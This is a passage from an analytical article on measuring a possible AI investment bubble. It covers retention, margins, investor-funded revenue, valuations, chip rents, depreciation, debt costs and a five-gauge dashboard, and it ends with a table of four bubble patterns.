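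A comparison between a lab and an application maker should use the lab's margin after training costs. For Anthropic, that is 42%, not the estimated 85%. A high margin at an application maker can be a bad sign, as Randle warned.

Retention shows whether customers stay after the first excitement, but higher spending by those who remain can hide departures. If ten customers each spend $100,000, four leave and the other six double their spending, revenue retention is 120% although 40% of the customers have gone. When a lab sells through a cloud company, retention also depends on whether it is calculated from the customer's spending or from what the lab receives. If a customer spends $100 in both years and the cloud company raises its fee from $10 to $20, retention is 100% on the customer's spending but only 89% on the lab's receipts.

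Outsiders are poor at estimating retention. In June, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%. The company's prospectus later reported about 900%.

Many start-ups are too young to have a meaningful figure. Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners, which invests in venture funds, described a typical case on a podcast that 董 summarised. A company leaves a start-up training programme and announces that its annual recurring revenue has gone from zero to $5 million in a month. No customer has had to renew yet, the start-ups are selling to one another, and the figure is one month's sales times twelve. Verdiyan guessed that perhaps one in nine such companies really has a few million dollars of recurring revenue.

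#### Who pays the customers' bills

Almost no AI company publishes the share of its revenue that comes from other AI companies. The equivalent figure for dot-coms would have exposed Yahoo's weakness in 2000. But this share doesn't show how financially secure the customers are. Mercor, which supplies people to help train AI models, relies on the biggest AI companies for its fast growth, according to The Information. Sales to Anthropic, which earns enough to cover its computing costs, are safer than sales to a company that needs new investors every year.

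A better version multiplies each customer's share of revenue by the part of that customer's costs that investors pay. In the third quarter OpenAI had adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion and revenue of $10 billion, so investors paid for roughly 52% of its spending. If a supplier earned 30% of its revenue from OpenAI, about 16% of its revenue would come from OpenAI's investors. The calculation requires each large customer's accounts, which are available for very few start-ups.

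### Prices in later sales

A later share sale tests whether anyone agrees with the earlier price. The coding company Cursor was worth $2.6 billion at the end of 2024, $10 billion in June 2025 and $29.3 billion that November, according to Fortune (2025). Part of such a rise is the new money investors put in. The November round brought in $2.3 billion, so the company was worth $27 billion without it. If Cursor issued no other new shares between June and November, its share price rose about 170%, while its total valuation rose 193%.

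Successful companies raise money more often than struggling ones, so a list of recent rounds leaves out most of the bad news. Staff resell their shares more often than companies raise money, but part of any discount arises because those shares lack special rights.

Stock market listings would be the best evidence, but PitchBook expects AI companies to sell themselves to larger ones more often than they list. In October, Nvidia was in talks to buy the model developer Reflection, and Amazon was in talks to buy Decart. A buyer that also sells chips or computing may pay more than the business would fetch on the stock market, to keep a customer or a technology away from its rivals.

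One day's trading is a poor test even for a listed company. Anthropic's first-day value ranged from $1.5 trillion at the offering price to $2.01 trillion at the opening trade, or 19 to 25 times its run rate. A fall over several months would be more informative, especially if other AI companies' prices moved differently.

The investment firm GMO (2026) looks for a collapse of the most speculative shares while those of high-quality companies do much better, and it saw no such pattern in January. Among the listed AI companies in S&P Global's group, the largest beat the market in 2025 and the smallest gained less, which does not suggest a craze for small companies.

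### Extra readings for data centres

Most of the eight measures were designed for companies that sell software, so they are of little use for detecting overbuilding. Chip rents are a more direct measure. Business Engineer reports that one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip cost $3.05 an hour at launch, fell to $1.70 in mid-2025 and had recovered to $2.40 by mid-2026. Rising rents suggest a shortage, although a chip's rent also depends on how much better the newest chips are.

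Another test compares AI revenue with the equipment's depreciation. In early 2026, cloud and computing-rental companies had 19% headroom over depreciation, or 36% if chips last eight years rather than six. That headroom also has to pay for electricity, staff and a return to investors. Exponential View calculates that the industry needs about $223 billion a year to cover 2026's depreciation with a 50% margin. It estimated actual revenue at $175 billion a year, and data centres still under construction will add to depreciation.

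The interest rate on new debt shows how risky lenders think it is. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of CoreWeave's debt costs 7%, because contracts with customers who have strong credit ratings support it. Buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. The invented rental company, which borrowed $800 million, would pay $56 million a year in interest at 7% and about $124 million at the higher rate. Lenders seem to trust the customers CoreWeave already has under contract much more than its ability to find new ones.

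### Azhar's five gauges

Azhar combines several such readings into a dashboard of five gauges, each green, amber or red:

- Economic strain is AI capital spending as a share of the economy.
- Industry strain is investment divided by AI revenue.
- Revenue momentum is how fast AI revenue is growing.
- Valuation heat is how high share prices are relative to earnings.
- Funding quality is how safe the sources of money are.

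Nolan (2025) explains in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* that no more than one red gauge means a boom, two call for caution, and three or more mean a bubble. In November 2025 only the industry strain gauge was red, because AI revenue covered about a sixth of investment. The gauge turned red partly because a new method used revenue from the past twelve months instead of forecasts.

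By early 2026, two of Azhar's gauges were amber and none was red. In *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble*, he reported that industry strain had fallen from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months and expected it to drop below 3 by the second quarter. In each historical bubble he studied, including railways in 1872 and telecoms in 2000, at least three gauges were red before the crash.

The gauges are a sensible check on the sector as a whole, and Azhar states in advance what would change his mind, including industry strain returning towards 6 and funding getting worse. The terms that CoreWeave's bond buyers now want look like a sign of worse funding.

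But the thresholds are hard to defend. Azhar says industry strain peaked at just over 4 for telecoms, so AI was still above that peak when he no longer rated the gauge red. He puts more weight on the ratio's direction, and AI's was falling. But the shortfall can grow even as the ratio falls. If investment rises from $470 billion to $900 billion and revenue from $100 billion to $300 billion, the ratio drops from 4.7 to 3 while the gap widens from $370 billion to $600 billion.

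The ratio of capital spending to revenue also depends on which revenue figure is used. Exponential View attributes about $535 billion of 2026 capital spending to AI. That is 3.1 times the mid-2026 revenue run rate of $175 billion and 4.9 times the previous twelve months' revenue of $110 billion. The 4.9 ratio is too high because it compares a full year's planned spending with past sales, but the 3.1 ratio holds only if the latest pace of sales lasts.

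The dashboard's biggest weakness for locating a bubble is that it combines figures for the whole sector. If every AI application company collapsed, capital spending would hardly change, and most of these companies have no earnings from which to calculate valuation heat. Valuation heat can also stay low if the earnings themselves are too high, a possibility that an analyst named Higgins raised in Fortune (2026). The dashboard doesn't measure how much revenue comes from companies that rely on investors' money, either. Calculating the gauges separately for labs, other AI companies and data centres would fix part of this, but private companies would have to disclose far more than they do.

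### Readings for four patterns

No single measure can show where a bubble is, but some combinations of measures would fit one explanation much better than the others. The cut-offs in the table are judgements. High prices are only a warning sign of a bubble until a large fall follows.

| Pattern | Readings that would indicate it | Readings that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble among other AI companies | They cost at least 1.5 times as much as the labs per dollar of next year's sales, after correcting for share rights, and have lower margins and retention. Later sales then price them far below their last rounds while the labs' sales and valuations hold. | The price difference disappears on one complete list of companies, or later sales confirm their prices. If the labs fall just as far, the bubble is not confined to the others. |
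| Bubble in data centres | Chip rents fall as new capacity opens, revenue fails to cover depreciation and running costs, and lenders refuse to renew loans. Labs and application makers keep growing and benefit from cheaper computing. | Rents and use hold up after the planned capacity opens, and the equipment earns its cost back with a normal return. |
| Bubble across the sector | Required revenues add up to more than customers could plausibly spend, and investors' money pays for much of current revenue. Labs, other AI companies and their suppliers then lose similar shares of their value. | Customers outside AI pay for most sales from their own income, and revenue reaches what prices require. A lasting fall in only one group would also rule it out. |
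| No bubble | Revenue catches up with prices, margins stay positive after training, customers renew, and later sales confirm earlier valuations across all three groups. | Any of the three groups suffers a large, lasting fall after its prices had required growth or margins that the evidence at the time did not support. |
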